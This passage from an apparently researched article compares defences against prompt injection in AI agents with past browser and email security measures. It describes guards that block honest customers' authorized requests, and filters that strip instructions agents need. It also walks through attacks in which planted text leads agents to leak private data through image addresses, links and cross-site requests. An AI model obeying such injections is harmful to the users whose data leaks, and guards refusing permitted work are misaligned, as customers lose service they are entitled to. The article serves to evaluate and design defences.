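The fifteen detectors varied widely. JasperLS would have stopped 97.9% of the tasks, while Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on the kind of text agents read, would have stopped none. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, Horizon-Labs still caught 82.2% of the injections, so a company can avoid most of this loss by choosing its detector well. But Horizon-Labs' true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, even though it raised no false alarms in 339 results. On another benchmark, τ-bench, it flagged 0.7% of harmless results, which would mean 700 wrong blocks per attack at the invented attack rate.

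The choice of harmless examples can also make a detector look better than it is. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for misuse of an agent's memory. Its developers first measured false alarms in sessions where a defence had stopped an attack. When they tested the detector on 4,160 ordinary sessions, it flagged 41.2% of them.

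How many legitimate actions get blocked also depends on the configuration. *Parallax* (2026) reports a test of 50 routine actions, such as writing files and sending email. The strictest configuration blocked 18, 14 of them because of a classifier trained on the wording of injections. The default configuration sent the types of action that this classifier misclassified to another check, and blocked none.

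### Two guards in an online shop

A guard can also check the action itself. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such guards in a simulated shop, where an agent issues refunds and changes account details under the shop's policy. The attackers are customers who try to talk the agent into breaking that policy, so the test doesn't involve injections from web pages. It does show how the guards affect honest customers.

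Tool-Guard uses fixed rules in code to compare each proposed action with the shop's records. Policy-Guard uses a language model to check the proposed action against the policy and the conversation. Both guards return a blocked action to the agent with an explanation. Each guard ran on 1,242 conversations with honest customers. Tool-Guard intervened in 2.6% of them and Policy-Guard in 24.7%.

Some interventions were correct, because an agent serving an honest customer can still make a mistake, such as refunding money to the wrong place. The table shows what the guards blocked in these conversations.

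| Blocked action | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Not authorized | 32 | 52 |
| Authorized, allowed later in the conversation | 0 | 175 |
| Authorized, never allowed | 0 | 147 |

All 32 actions that Tool-Guard blocked were unauthorized. The agents also completed more honest requests with it (95.6%) than without it (92.7%), presumably because its explanations steered them back to the correct procedure.

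Policy-Guard delayed 175 actions until the agent had completed another step, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation. The customer got the right result but had to wait longer or answer another question. Blocking another 147 actions permanently did more damage. These blocks affected 101 conversations, and 100 of those failed. Across all honest conversations, failures rose from 91 without a guard to 174 with Policy-Guard. That rise of 83 is smaller than 100, so some of the 100 conversations might have failed anyway, or Policy-Guard might have prevented failures elsewhere.

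Agents took a forbidden or unauthorized action in 17.3% of attacks without a guard, 8.4% with Tool-Guard and 6.6% with Policy-Guard. If the shop chose Policy-Guard over Tool-Guard, it would lower the rate of such actions by less than two percentage points, but the share of honest requests completed would fall from 95.6% to 85.9%. The honest requests that Policy-Guard blocked were mostly for loyalty points, returns, password resets and account recovery, which attackers also often ask for.

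Much of this came from a checklist that told Policy-Guard which procedure applied to each tool. Removing the checklist in a test with Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the share of honest conversations with a block from 15.5% to 4.8%. The agent's failure rate under attack, which also counts legitimate help it withheld, rose from 25.3% to 26.5%.

A blocked agent may also pass the work to a person. In a harder version of the test, each attacker began with an honest request. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.8 transferred one conversation to human staff before the attack started, and GPT-5.6 Sol transferred two. With Policy-Guard, they transferred 19 and 29, out of about 350 each. The shop would have to pay someone to finish those requests.

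### Instructions that the agent needs

Many filters try to remove instructions from whatever the agent reads, but the agent may need some of them. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) adapted 89 command-line tasks to test this in *No More, No Less*. They moved an essential detail from the user's request to somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a file, and put an unrelated instruction beside it. In one task, the user wants to recover missing data from a database. A file contains the information that a corrupted log must be repaired to recover all eleven records, along with an unrelated instruction to save the computer's system version.

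In tests on three models, six defences against prompt injection all made the agents less likely to carry out an unrelated instruction, but the agents also solved fewer tasks. With a defence called SIC, GPT-5.4 mini carried out the instruction in 3% of runs instead of 65%, but its share of solved tasks fell from 36% to 1% because SIC removed useful detail along with the instruction.

Task Shield, which uses the model itself to check whether an instruction serves the user's goal, did much better on GPT-5.4 mini. The agent followed the distraction in 7% of runs and still solved 33% of tasks. The researchers couldn't reproduce this result with the other two models, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen-3.6, and they suspect the method works only when the model is accurate enough at this check.

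Some models can make the distinction without a defence. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored 94% of the distractions it saw and solved 77% of the tasks in which it saw the missing detail, counting only tasks it could also solve from full instructions. GPT-5.5 solved 85% on the same measure but ignored only 27% of the distractions. These results don't show that Opus would resist a determined attacker, since the distractions were harmless and nobody tuned them to fool it. Most users would lose less from the defences than these tests show, because the researchers designed every task to depend on an instruction from outside the request.

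A stricter design wouldn't obviously help here. CaMeL already fails at tasks where the agent has to read something before it can plan. Mavali and colleagues add that it isn't realistic to write CaMeL's policies in advance for long command-line jobs, where each step depends on the result of the last.

### Lockdown Mode

A company can turn off the features that send data out instead of filtering individual actions. OpenAI does this in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it introduced for organisations in February 2026 and began offering to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the changes.

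| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images in answers | May not appear, and ChatGPT can't retrieve any from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor | No network access |
| Files for data analysis | Only those the user uploads |
| File uploads, image generation and memory | Still available |

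Personal accounts also lose ChatGPT's finance and shopping-agent features. In larger organisations, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them to avoid actions whose results an attacker might see, so someone has to work out who can see each action's results.

In Lockdown Mode, the London user can still ask for cars, but the listings may be out of date and some of the cars may already be sold. In exchange, the car company receives no request, and the letter-by-letter leaks described earlier don't work.

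OpenAI says in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) that it designed Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users don't need it. The Next Web judges in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. This supports leaving the choice to users. If attacks are rare, turning these features off for everyone would take useful tools from millions of people to protect a few, while an executive with valuable secrets may gladly give up agent mode.

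A user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which makes the mode less inconvenient but removes its protection from that chat. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, the agent from which PromptArmor had extracted emails earlier in the year. It also doesn't stop an injection in an uploaded file from making an answer wrong.

For everyone else, OpenAI leaves the risky features available and puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some of them, including internet access in Codex. It plans to remove each label once its safeguards are good enough for general use.

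### Vulnerability or intended behaviour?

Sometimes a vendor decides that a reported leak doesn't justify changing the feature, as Google did at first with the image leak in Antigravity. Google has also labeled leaks from Antigravity a "known issue", which makes them ineligible for a reward, so researchers have less reason to look for new versions.

In October 2025 the security company Checkmarx reported a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* describes how Copilot Chat could read an attacker's article and then display an image whose address contained a developer's secret key. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix. It replied that the attack needed several actions that users don't take by default, didn't work reliably in every environment, and came with warnings. Microsoft also assumes that developers review and trust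 the code they choose to run. It did pass the report to its engineers so they could consider making the behaviour clearer to users.

Google's Gemini already refuses to load outside images, but Checkmarx showed that an injection could make it produce an ordinary link with private data in the address, which would leak the data if the user clicked. Google closed the report after four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It explained that a security bug triggers monitoring and escalation for the product team, and that this risk wasn't severe enough to justify them.

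Checkmarx, which sells security software, accepts Google's answer but wants users to be warned, since they now carry the risk. It points out that Google removes links it already knows to be malicious, but an attacker can register a new domain. It criticizes Microsoft more harshly, saying the company ignored an obvious remedy, a strict content security policy for images.

I think Checkmarx is right to treat the two cases differently. An assistant that couldn't show links could hardly cite its sources, so Google would have to remove a feature that nearly everyone uses. A developer who can't see external images in a coding assistant loses much less, and other products have accepted that loss. Microsoft's point about trusted code is weak here, because the hostile text can be in an article rather than in code the developer chose to run. Checkmarx does concede that getting an agent to read the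 article can be difficult.

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, gave a similar answer in 2025. Researchers at Zenity Labs had hidden an injection in a customer-support ticket, which Cursor's agent read through a connection to the ticket system. Cursor called this a known issue and told users to connect only to sources with trusted content, but a support team has to read tickets from strangers. Willison doubts the advice is practical, because attackers can get text into so many places.

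As a less restrictive precaution, he suggests giving coding agents login keys only for test accounts with strict spending limits. The agent keeps all its features, and a thief gets little from a stolen key. This doesn't help someone whose agent reads their email, since there is no test version of a person's private messages.

### Missing figures from real products

The nearest thing to public data on wrong blocks in a deployed product is Anthropic's test of auto mode on its own employees' tool calls, described in the last section. The fast first check alone would have stopped 8.5% of legitimate calls, according to a summary by gu-log (2026), so the slower second check, which brought this down to 0.4%, prevents most of the damage. But the employees' work may not resemble that of other customers. On the deliberately ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues designed, auto mode blocked 22 of 111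 legitimate actions, or 19.8%, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

Vendors don't appear to publish comparable figures for their other restrictions. Outsiders can't tell how many of ChatGPT's link warnings are for pages users wanted, how many good links Gemini removes, or how often Claude fails to finish a task because it can't follow a link. OpenAI could count how often people turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat, which would give a rough idea of how much they miss the features.

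These losses are hard to measure, partly because a log of blocked actions doesn't record which ones the user wanted. Someone has to judge each case, often by reading private conversations. To show with 95% confidence that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in 100,000 legitimate actions, reviewers would need to find no wrong blocks in a random sample of about 300,000 of them. Even that sample would miss people who stopped asking for something because it failed the last time.

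## How did web browsers handle features that were also used for attacks?

Browser makers began restricting legitimate features that attackers also used long before AI agents existed. Unlike most AI companies, they often argue in public about what their restrictions break, sometimes with counts of the affected pages. In several cases they found a signal that easily distinguished legitimate use from attacks. Most of those signals depend on a person operating the browser, so they work less well when an agent is operating it.

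### Links that deleted pages

On 4 May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing seem faster by prefetching, which meant requesting the pages linked from the current page before the user clicked on them. A day later, users of Backpack, an online organiser, reported that their pages were disappearing.

Fried (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, explained the cause on the blog of 37signals, the company behind Backpack. Some Backpack links deleted things, and the accelerator opened them along with all the others. When a person clicked one of these links, a script asked whether they were sure, but the accelerator requested the address without running the script. Readers of the post described similar problems. One had lost sales leads from a company database, and another couldn't use webmail because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link.

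Nobody was attacking Backpack, but the accelerator needed a way to tell links that show a page from links that delete one. The web's standard already provided a signal in the type of request. Opening a page takes a GET request, while a POST request sends data for the server to process, such as a filled-in form. The 1990s standard for HTTP/1.0, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, said that GET "should never" do anything except retrieve. Fielding's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, the later version in force in 2005, changed this to "SHOULD NOT". If every site follows the rule, software can open any ordinary link without understanding what the page is for.

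David Heinemeier Hansson, who created Ruby on Rails, the framework behind Backpack, blamed Google. In *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, he compared the program to a dangerous car. In the comments on Fried's post, he argued that "should not" leaves room for exceptions, and that many developers considered a login page enough reason for one. Search engines' crawlers also follow links, but they couldn't get past a login. The accelerator ran on the user's computer, so it could reach whatever the user could. His critics replied that developers had ignored a rule written for this kind of software.

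37signals first refused any request labelled as a prefetch. Hansson, in *Google*, reported that it had switched Backpack to POST by 7 May. He promised that the next version of Rails would make this easy for other developers, but he still wanted Google to withdraw the accelerator. Switching from GET to POST meant replacing links with forms or scripts, and he did not expect developers to do that overnight. The accelerator disappeared for a while and came back in October, when Tilkov (2005), in *GWA vs. RoR*, recorded a second round of the same argument. Google discontinued the accelerator in 2008.

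The accelerator no longer exists, but the rule is still in use. According to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, browsers rely on it when they prefetch pages, although only the site's own code can make sure that a GET changes nothing. The rule also has a drawback for sites that follow it. Gruber (2005) complained that the accelerator would distort visitor statistics by requesting pages that nobody read, and compared this to ordering everything on a takeaway menu before deciding what to eat.

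For AI agents, the rule's main limitation is that it protects the server's data but not the visitor's, so the London car search counts as safe. In June 2026, *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, 2026) standardised a request that counts as safe, like GET, but carries its search terms in the body, like POST. Sites can use it to keep search terms out of addresses. But it also makes the limitation more serious, because software that let an agent make any "safe" request would let it send far more text than fits in an address.

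### A new window needs a click

Websites open new windows for logins, payments and documents, and advertisers used the same function to cover people's screens with pop-ups. Browsers began blocking new windows unless the user had just clicked or pressed a key on the page, a signal called user activation.

Ahmed and Medley's *Making user activation consistent across APIs* describes the version of user activation that Chrome adopted in 2019. For every page, including embedded ones, Chrome records whether the user has ever interacted with it and whether they have done so recently. Opening a window requires a recent interaction and resets that record, so one click can open only one window. Making a phone vibrate requires only that the user has interacted with the page at some point.

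The browser's record of a recent user action lasted about a second in Ahmed and Medley's description. text/plain's *Browser Basics User Gestures* (2020) gives five seconds, a figure its writer last checked in June 2025. Pressing a mouse button counts as such an action, but scrolling doesn't. Nguyen (2023), in a bug report for Safari's engine, quotes the web standard's requirement that the event be "trusted", meaning that it came from the browser and not from a script on the page simulating a click. Browsers now use the same record to control many other features, such as writing to the clipboard, going full screen and asking the user for a file.

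text/plain calls this one of the weakest protections a browser has, though the simplest to build. A click shows that the user did something, but not that they wanted a new window. A site can show a fake play button and open an advertisement when someone presses it. In a worse version, the site asks the visitor to hold down the Enter key, opens a window on another site, and lets the same key press confirm a transaction there.

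The signal also blocks windows that people want. Mozilla's *The pop-up window is blocked* describes a politico.com reader who clicked a button to log in to Facebook and post a comment. Facebook's code waited for Firefox to respond to a query about stored data before opening the login window. By then Firefox no longer connected the window with the click, so the reader had to click again. Chrome's 2019 design fixed some problems of this kind. Previously, a page that started one short timer from another could fail to open a window even a tenth of a second after a click.

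In January 2019, Chrome also blocked tabs that people were trying to open themselves. Android Police's *Chrome's pop-up blocker is going haywire if you're using certain extensions* (2019) reported that even an ordinary click on a link could fail. A separate experiment that affected browser extensions triggered the problem, although the timing suggests that the new design did.

Browser makers are still adjusting the rule. In April, klee (2026) proposed that Safari's engine keep its record of an earlier interaction when the user moves to another page on the same site. The engine would discard the record if a different site had redirected the user on the way, because that site could otherwise use a click meant for another site. klee calls this a confused deputy attack, the problem that Hardy found in his compiler.

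### Requests that use someone's login

A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in the browser, which the browser sends back with later requests to that site. A bank's website, for example, uses cookies to match a request for a balance to the person who logged in a minute earlier. Browsers traditionally sent the cookie no matter which site started the request, so people could click a link on one site and arrive at another already logged in.

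In cross-site request forgery, an attacker acts as the user by exploiting the way browsers attach cookies automatically. Suppose someone is logged in to their bank and opens the attacker's page in another tab. The page contains a hidden form addressed to the bank, with a transfer already filled in, and a script submits it. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the bank receives the same request its own form would have sent. Using POST doesn't prevent this, because a form on any site can send a POST to any other. The attack is even easier when a site lets GET requests delete data, because an image tag with the right address is enough. According to a comment on Hansson's first post, one developer who had defended GET links for deletion in the 2005 argument changed position for this reason.

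For years the usual defence was a token, a random value that the bank puts in its own forms and expects to get back. The attacker's page can't read the bank's page, so it can't include the token. This works well, but every site's developers have to remember to add the token.

The SameSite setting lets the browser handle part of the defense against forged requests. A site can give each cookie one of three values, and the browser decides whether to send the cookie based on that value and which site started the request.

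| SameSite value | When the browser sends the cookie |
|---|---|
| Strict | Only when the request starts on the cookie's own site, or the user opens the site directly |
| Lax | Also when the user follows an ordinary link from another site |
| None | With every request, including forms and images on other sites |

The SameSite=Lax cookie setting relies on the rule that following an ordinary link should only retrieve something. The browser therefore still sends the cookie when a user follows a link from another site, so a site that deletes things in response to GET requests is still exposed to cross-site request forgery.

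Few sites set a SameSite value for their cookies, and in February 2020 Chrome began to treat cookies without one as Lax. This could break legitimate services. Some payment and sign-in companies return the customer to a shop by submitting a form from their own site. Under Lax, the browser doesn't send the shop's cookie with that form, so the shop's site can't identify the customer. Chrome therefore added a temporary exception for cookies less than two minutes old.

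On 3 April 2020 Google rolled back the change. Most sites were ready, but the pandemic had just made people dependent on websites for banking, groceries, government services and healthcare, and Google did not want to risk breaking any of them. It resumed the rollout on 14 July. Lax has since remained the default in Chrome and in Microsoft's Edge, which uses the same engine. Firefox and Safari had not adopted the same default by 2025.

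### Agents and the same-origin policy

AI agents have brought back a version of this attack. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes tests on several unnamed browsers with built-in agents. When the agent opened a page, the browser attached the user's cookies. A hostile page could therefore tell the agent to open a service where the user was logged in, read something private, and put it in another request. Trail of Bits considers this functionally identical to cross-site request forgery. SameSite would presumably not stop it, because a browser that treats the agent's request as the user's own would not identify it as coming from another site.

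In another test, the hostile page contained a sign-in link like the ones services send by email. The agent opened it while summarising the page, which logged the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then have typed private information into that account, believing it was their own.

Trail of Bits' simplest remedy is to run the agent in a separate browser without the user's cookies. The agent then can't read private pages by accident, but it also can't check an order or answer a message on a site where the user is logged in. The user could log in again inside the agent's browser, but that takes time and gives the agent access to the account.

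Its longer-term proposal extends the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one site's page from reading another's. The software would keep a list of every site whose content has entered the conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list were empty, only to the listed site if there were one, and nowhere if there were two or more.

In the London example, an agent that had read the article could no longer open the car-search site, so that attack would fail. But the agent could still open pages on the article's own site. The article's writer could tell it to open an address there with the user's city added to the end, because what the user has typed doesn't count as coming from a site. The rule would also stop an agent from comparing prices in two shops. Search results come from many sites, so an agent that had run a search couldn't open any of the results. Trail of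 Bits calls the approach flexible, but in this form it would rule out much of what people want a browsing agent to do.

Existing browsers with agents follow no common rule for reading embedded pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven of them in January and February 2026. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode read content that a page had embedded from another site. The others, including Atlas without agent mode, didn't read embedded pages at all, even from the same site. That is stricter than the same-origin policy, and it means a summary can leave out part of what the user sees.

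Roesner and Kohlbrenner used a planted instruction to steal data across sites in Atlas' agent mode. They didn't complete the attack on the other three browsers, but found that a successful injection could do the same there. They conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include an end-to-end injection attack.

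### Third-party cookies

SameSite lets a site restrict its own cookies. A site that tracks people across the web will set it to None, so its cookie becomes a third-party cookie whenever a user visits another site that contains its content.

When a news page includes an advertiser's image, the browser sends the advertiser's cookie with its request for the image. An advertiser with images on thousands of sites can use that cookie to recognise the same browser on all of them. The same mechanism keeps people logged in to comment boxes and documents embedded in other sites, and helps advertising companies detect fraud. A browser can detect that a cookie belongs to another site, but not whether it is used to keep someone logged in or to track what they read.

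Safari has blocked third-party cookies by default since 2020. In January of that year, Google announced that Chrome would phase them out within two years, but it postponed the deadline three times. In 2024 it proposed letting users choose instead. In April 2025 it dropped its plan for a separate prompt and left Chrome's settings unchanged, with third-party cookies on by default. Later that year it retired most of the replacement technologies it had been developing.

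Google explained that publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers disagreed about the change. The cost to businesses that relied on the cookies decided the outcome, but Google's situation was unusual. It earns most of its money from advertising, and the UK's competition authority was supervising the plan because the change might have hurt Google's competitors. Apple, which has much less to lose from weaker advertising, accepted broken sites for the sake of privacy. The episode shows that a restriction can fail if too many legitimate services need what it blocks, even when the signal is easy to read.

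### Images that swallow page text

In 2017 Chrome's developers found a much less disruptive restriction. Sometimes an attacker can insert a little HTML into another site's page, for instance through a badly written comment form, but can't run a script there. The attacker can still insert an image tag whose address has an opening quotation mark but no closing one. The browser treats everything up to the next matching quotation mark as part of the address. If a form follows, the address may include the secret token that protects the form against cross-site request forgery. The browser then sends all of this to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image.

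A content security policy can prevent this, but each site has to write one. Mike West, an engineer on Chrome, looked for a check the browser could apply to every site. Text captured in this way usually spans several lines and contains HTML tags, which begin with a less-than sign (`<`). A normal address contains neither a line break nor a raw less-than sign. In *Intent to Remove*, West (2017) proposed blocking any web request whose original address contained both.

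West (2017), in *Intent to Deprecate*, had first suggested a broader rule that would block every address with a line break. But another developer, Simon Pieters, searched about 500,000 pages and found 17 deliberate uses, mostly images whose data is in the address itself and spans several lines. By Chrome's own counts, ordinary web requests with line breaks were also too common to block.

| Address contains | Page views where Chrome reads such an address | Page views where Chrome requests one |
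|---|---|---|
| A line break | 0.4708% | 0.2749% |
| A line break and `<` | 0.0189% | 0.0110% (estimate) |

West estimated the last figure because Chrome had converted the less-than signs before it counted requests. About 58% of page views with a line break in an address led to a request, so he applied the same ratio to the 0.0189%. Requiring both characters reduced the number of affected page views by a factor of about 25.

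An estimated 0.011% of page views is still a lot for a browser as popular as Chrome, so West examined what would break. The details are in *Prevent requests to URLs containing raw `\n` and `<`*, a discussion on the site of WHATWG, the group that maintains the web's main standards. In a crawl of 100,000 sites, 96 pages contained such an address and only 25 requested one. Twenty of those 25 were already broken. Several had an error message in place of an image's address, and others had a missing or curly quotation mark. The remaining 5 contained advertising or tracking scripts that would stop working. West expected the companies behind these scripts to fix them quickly once they lost money.

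Later that year, Chrome began blocking requests to HTTP(S) URLs that contained both a newline and a `<` character. In 2019 a reader of West's announcement reported that the block had broken the settings page of an old router, whose manufacturer was unlikely to fix it. West, posting as mkwst in *Consider blocking requests to HTTP(S) URLs that contain both `\n` and `<`*, had asked Mozilla to add the same block to Firefox. A Mozilla developer called it a very good idea, but the request was still open and unassigned in November 2025.

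Checking addresses for line breaks and less-than signs worked because the attacker had so little control. The browser copied the page's text into the address unchanged, and the attacker had no script to clean it up. A language model can clean up the text itself. Given an injected instruction to put a user's home city in an address, the model writes `/car_search/London`, which is as well formed as an address a person would write. It can also pick out the one secret that matters, or encode a whole paragraph. The browser's check would find nothing wrong with these addresses.

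### Devices on the home network

Some websites need to contact a device in the user's home or a program on the user's computer. A hostile site can use the same ability to send a router forged requests that arrive from inside the home. It can also find out which devices are present and use the combination to recognise the user.

Some addresses, such as those beginning with 192.168, are reserved for local networks, so a browser can detect when a website sends a request to one. But the address doesn't show whether the site is hostile, because legitimate sites send such requests too. Under an earlier plan, the browser would have checked whether the device accepted requests from public websites, but old routers and printers can't respond to that check without new software. Chrome for Developers (2025) announced in June that Chrome would ask the user instead. A site can request this permission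 only over an encrypted connection. Companies can approve or refuse particular sites in advance so that their employees aren't asked.

The prompt reached ordinary users with Chrome 142 in late October 2025, and some familiar services immediately depended on users granting permission. Northwestern University's *Duo Desktop* explains that the university's login system contacts a program on the user's own computer, and tells people to click "Allow". The storage company Box warned that its button for opening a file in a desktop program would stop working without permission. *SharePoint / OneDrive Prompt to Access Local Network*, from the Canadian university UFV, also tells users to click "Allow" for Microsoft's file services.

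These instructions are correct, but they make the prompt less effective as a warning. Someone who has learned to click "Allow" to log in to work may do the same on a hostile site. The prompt also covers more access than many sites need. UFV describes it as permission to look for and connect to any device on the network, whereas Box says it contacts only its own program on the same computer. Still, a prompt that appears once per site should tire people less than one that appears for every command, and a site with no reason to contact a user's router now needs permission to do so.

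The first version did not cover several kinds of connection, including those used for live chat and video calls, but Google planned to add them. The permission is still part of Chrome in 2026.

### Which signals can an agent supply?

The successful restrictions relied on a signal that was hard for attackers to fake and easy for legitimate sites to provide. For example, a user whose login window doesn't open can click again, and only five working pages in 100,000 sites contained scripts that West's rule would stop. With an AI agent, the signal comes from a different source and sometimes has a different meaning.

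| Signal | Can an agent's software supply it? |
|---|---|
| The request only retrieves a page | Yes, but the address can still contain private data |
| A recent click or key press | Yes, but it no longer shows that a person acted |
| The site that started the request | Only if the software records which pages the model has read |
| A malformed address | No, because the model's addresses are normally well formed |
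| A local destination | Yes, the software can check this reliably |
| The user's permission | Only by asking the user |

The click is the most misleading of these. PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers' hands at last* quotes Chrome's documentation, in which an agent simulates clicks and typing "as though it were the human user". A script on a page can't make a trusted click, but software that controls the browser from outside can. If an article contains an instruction to press a search button and the agent follows it, the browser may record a recent interaction and unlock everything that a person's click would unlock, even though the user only asked for a summary. The agent's click is evidence of the model's decision, which a planted instruction may have caused.

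The site that started a request is a more promising signal, but it is harder to identify when an AI model makes the request than in an ordinary browser. When a form on one site sends data to another, the browser can identify the page that contained the form. A model that has read five pages may act because of any of them, or because of the user. CaMeL and FIDES track this kind of origin, but they also block some legitimate tasks.

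Permission prompts are still meaningful if they reach a person. An agent that can only operate web pages can't press "Allow" in the browser's own dialog, but an agent that controls the whole screen might be able to. The same uncertainty affects WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a website describe its functions to agents so that they don't have to click through pages as a person would. In December 2025, W3C (2025) recorded a discussion of which of these functions should need consent, for example because they delete something. The participants wanted to avoid having the site and the agent both ask about the same action. They also worried that a malicious site could insert its own text into the browser's trusted dialog.

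Browsers could record an agent's clicks separately and require a person's click for purchases, deletions and messages. A click on one of these would then again be some evidence that a person wanted the action. But a user who had told an agent to book a flight would have to come back to click, and if this happened often, people would probably click as readily as they approve other prompts.

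## How did email and office programs handle the same problem?

Anyone can send an email to anyone, so email developers had to deal with hostile content decades before AI agents began to read inboxes. They tried blocking pictures, fetching them on the user's behalf, asking for permission and labelling files from the internet. The best evidence is about macros, the small programs inside Office documents, because security companies measured what attackers did after Microsoft restricted macros.

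### Pictures that report back

An email can contain pictures that the recipient's program has to fetch from the sender's server. *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, explains how senders use such pictures to track people. The sender adds an invisible one-pixel picture with a different address in each recipient's copy, such as `example.com/pixel?reader=ann`. When Ann opens the email, her program requests that address, and the sender learns when she opened the email and roughly where she was. If the program also sends a cookie, a tracking company can connect her email address to her web browsing.

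Newsletters also use tracking pixels, which work exactly like a spammer's. According to Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, these pixels were the only way publishers could tell whether anyone opened an issue, and publishers used the open rate to sell advertising.

Gmail used to hide external images until the user asked to see them. de Kloet (2009) explained in *Now displaying images in messages from your contacts* that Gmail did this because spammers could use images to check that an address was real. Images from friends and family rarely posed that risk, so Gmail began to show images from the user's contacts without asking. The address book that users already kept served as the approved list.

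In December 2013 Gmail began to show pictures in emails by default. Rae-Grant (2013) explained in *Images Now Showing* that Google's servers would fetch each picture, check it for known viruses and pass it on. The sender's server therefore doesn't receive the reader's IP address. Users could change the settings if they wanted Gmail to keep asking before it showed pictures.

A server that makes requests on someone else's behalf is called a proxy. If it waits until the user opens an email before it fetches the picture, the sender still learns when the user opened it. *SoK* notes that a mail server can hide that time too, by fetching every picture as soon as the email arrives. Apple (2021) announced a feature of this kind, Mail Privacy Protection, in June 2021. Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* explains that the Mail app downloads pictures in the background whether or not the user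 opens the email. The requests pass through two relays with different operators. Only one relay has the user's IP address, and only the other has the picture.

Readers still see every picture, but senders can no longer count opens accurately. Suppose a newsletter has 1,000 subscribers, half of them use Apple's feature, and 30% of each half open an issue. The publisher would count all 500 Apple users and 150 of the others as having opened it, for an open rate of 65% instead of 30%.

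Downloading everything could also hide some of an AI agent's choices. In Radware's attack on ChatGPT, the attacker emailed a list of ready-made addresses, and the ones ChatGPT opened spelled out private data. If the software had opened all of them when the email arrived, the attacker would have learned nothing from the requests. This wouldn't have helped with Paul's coffee-shop site, where each page led to 27 more. The software would have fetched the links on whichever page Claude chose, and those requests would have revealed the choice.

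### A secret inside the address

Gmail and Apple hide the reader, but their servers request each web address exactly as it appears in the email. Hiding the reader is enough against a tracking pixel because the sender wrote the whole address before sending the email, so it can only contain things the sender already knew.

*Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, 2018) showed how to put the decrypted text of an email into the address. The attack targets OpenPGP and S/MIME, the two main standards for encrypting email so that only the people writing to each other can read it. The attacker needs a copy of an encrypted message, perhaps from a hacked mail server, and uses the recipient's email program to decrypt it.

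The simpler attack relies on the unclosed image tag that Chrome's developers had dealt with a year earlier. The attacker sends the recipient a new email that begins with an image tag whose address points to the attacker's server and has no closing quotation mark. The stolen encrypted message comes next, followed by the missing quotation mark. The recipient's program decrypts the message and joins the pieces into a single page, so the decrypted text becomes part of the image's address. When the program requests the image, it sends the text to the attacker.

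This attack worked directly against five programs. Apple's Mail apps for the Mac and the iPhone loaded images automatically, so the recipient only had to open the email. Thunderbird didn't load them by default, but Poddebniak and colleagues could disguise a form so that a click anywhere in the message submitted the decrypted text. Thunderbird had contained the flaw since its first version in 2003.

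The other attack changes the encrypted text itself. S/MIME divides a message into blocks, and the recipient's program recovers each readable block P from the encrypted blocks C like this:

Pᵢ = dec(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

The symbol ⊕ stands for an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. Anything combined with itself in this way gives all zeros, so it cancels out. Encrypted emails tend to begin with the same standard text, so the attacker usually knows one readable block, Pᵢ. To turn it into some new text N, the attacker replaces Cᵢ₋₁ with Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Pᵢ ⊕ N. The recipient's program then calculates

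dec(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Pᵢ ⊕ N = Pᵢ ⊕ Pᵢ ⊕ N = N.

The change also turns the block before it into random characters, but the attacker can put these where the email program will ignore them. The attacker can repeat this to write an image tag into a message without the key. OpenPGP messages are harder to alter because programs usually compress the text before encrypting it, and some programs refuse to show a message that someone has changed.

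Poddebniak and colleagues found ways to leak decrypted text in 23 of the 35 S/MIME programs they tested and 10 of the 28 OpenPGP programs. Blocking images did not reliably prevent leaks. Of 48 email programs, 13 loaded external images by default and the rest blocked them or asked first. The researchers got around blocking in 22 programs by using other HTML features that fetch content, and in 11 by using style instructions. In three programs, they only had to encrypt the email. Microsoft's filter in EchoLeak had a similar gap, since it recognised only the usual way of writing an image.

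Real spammers don't seem to have needed any of this. The researchers searched more than ten million spam emails from 1997 to 2018 and found only ordinary outside images.

The first fixes were weak. Enigmail, an encryption add-on for Thunderbird, put quotation marks between the parts of an email to try to end the web address early, a countermeasure that Böck (2018) describes testing. According to The Intercept's *In Apple Mail, There's No Protecting PGP-Encrypted Messages* (2018), Böck reported a trivial way around Enigmail's fixes on 17 May, and a new version stopped that exploit four days later. Meanwhile, Thunderbird advised people to keep remote content turned off and not to click "allow now" in encrypted emails.

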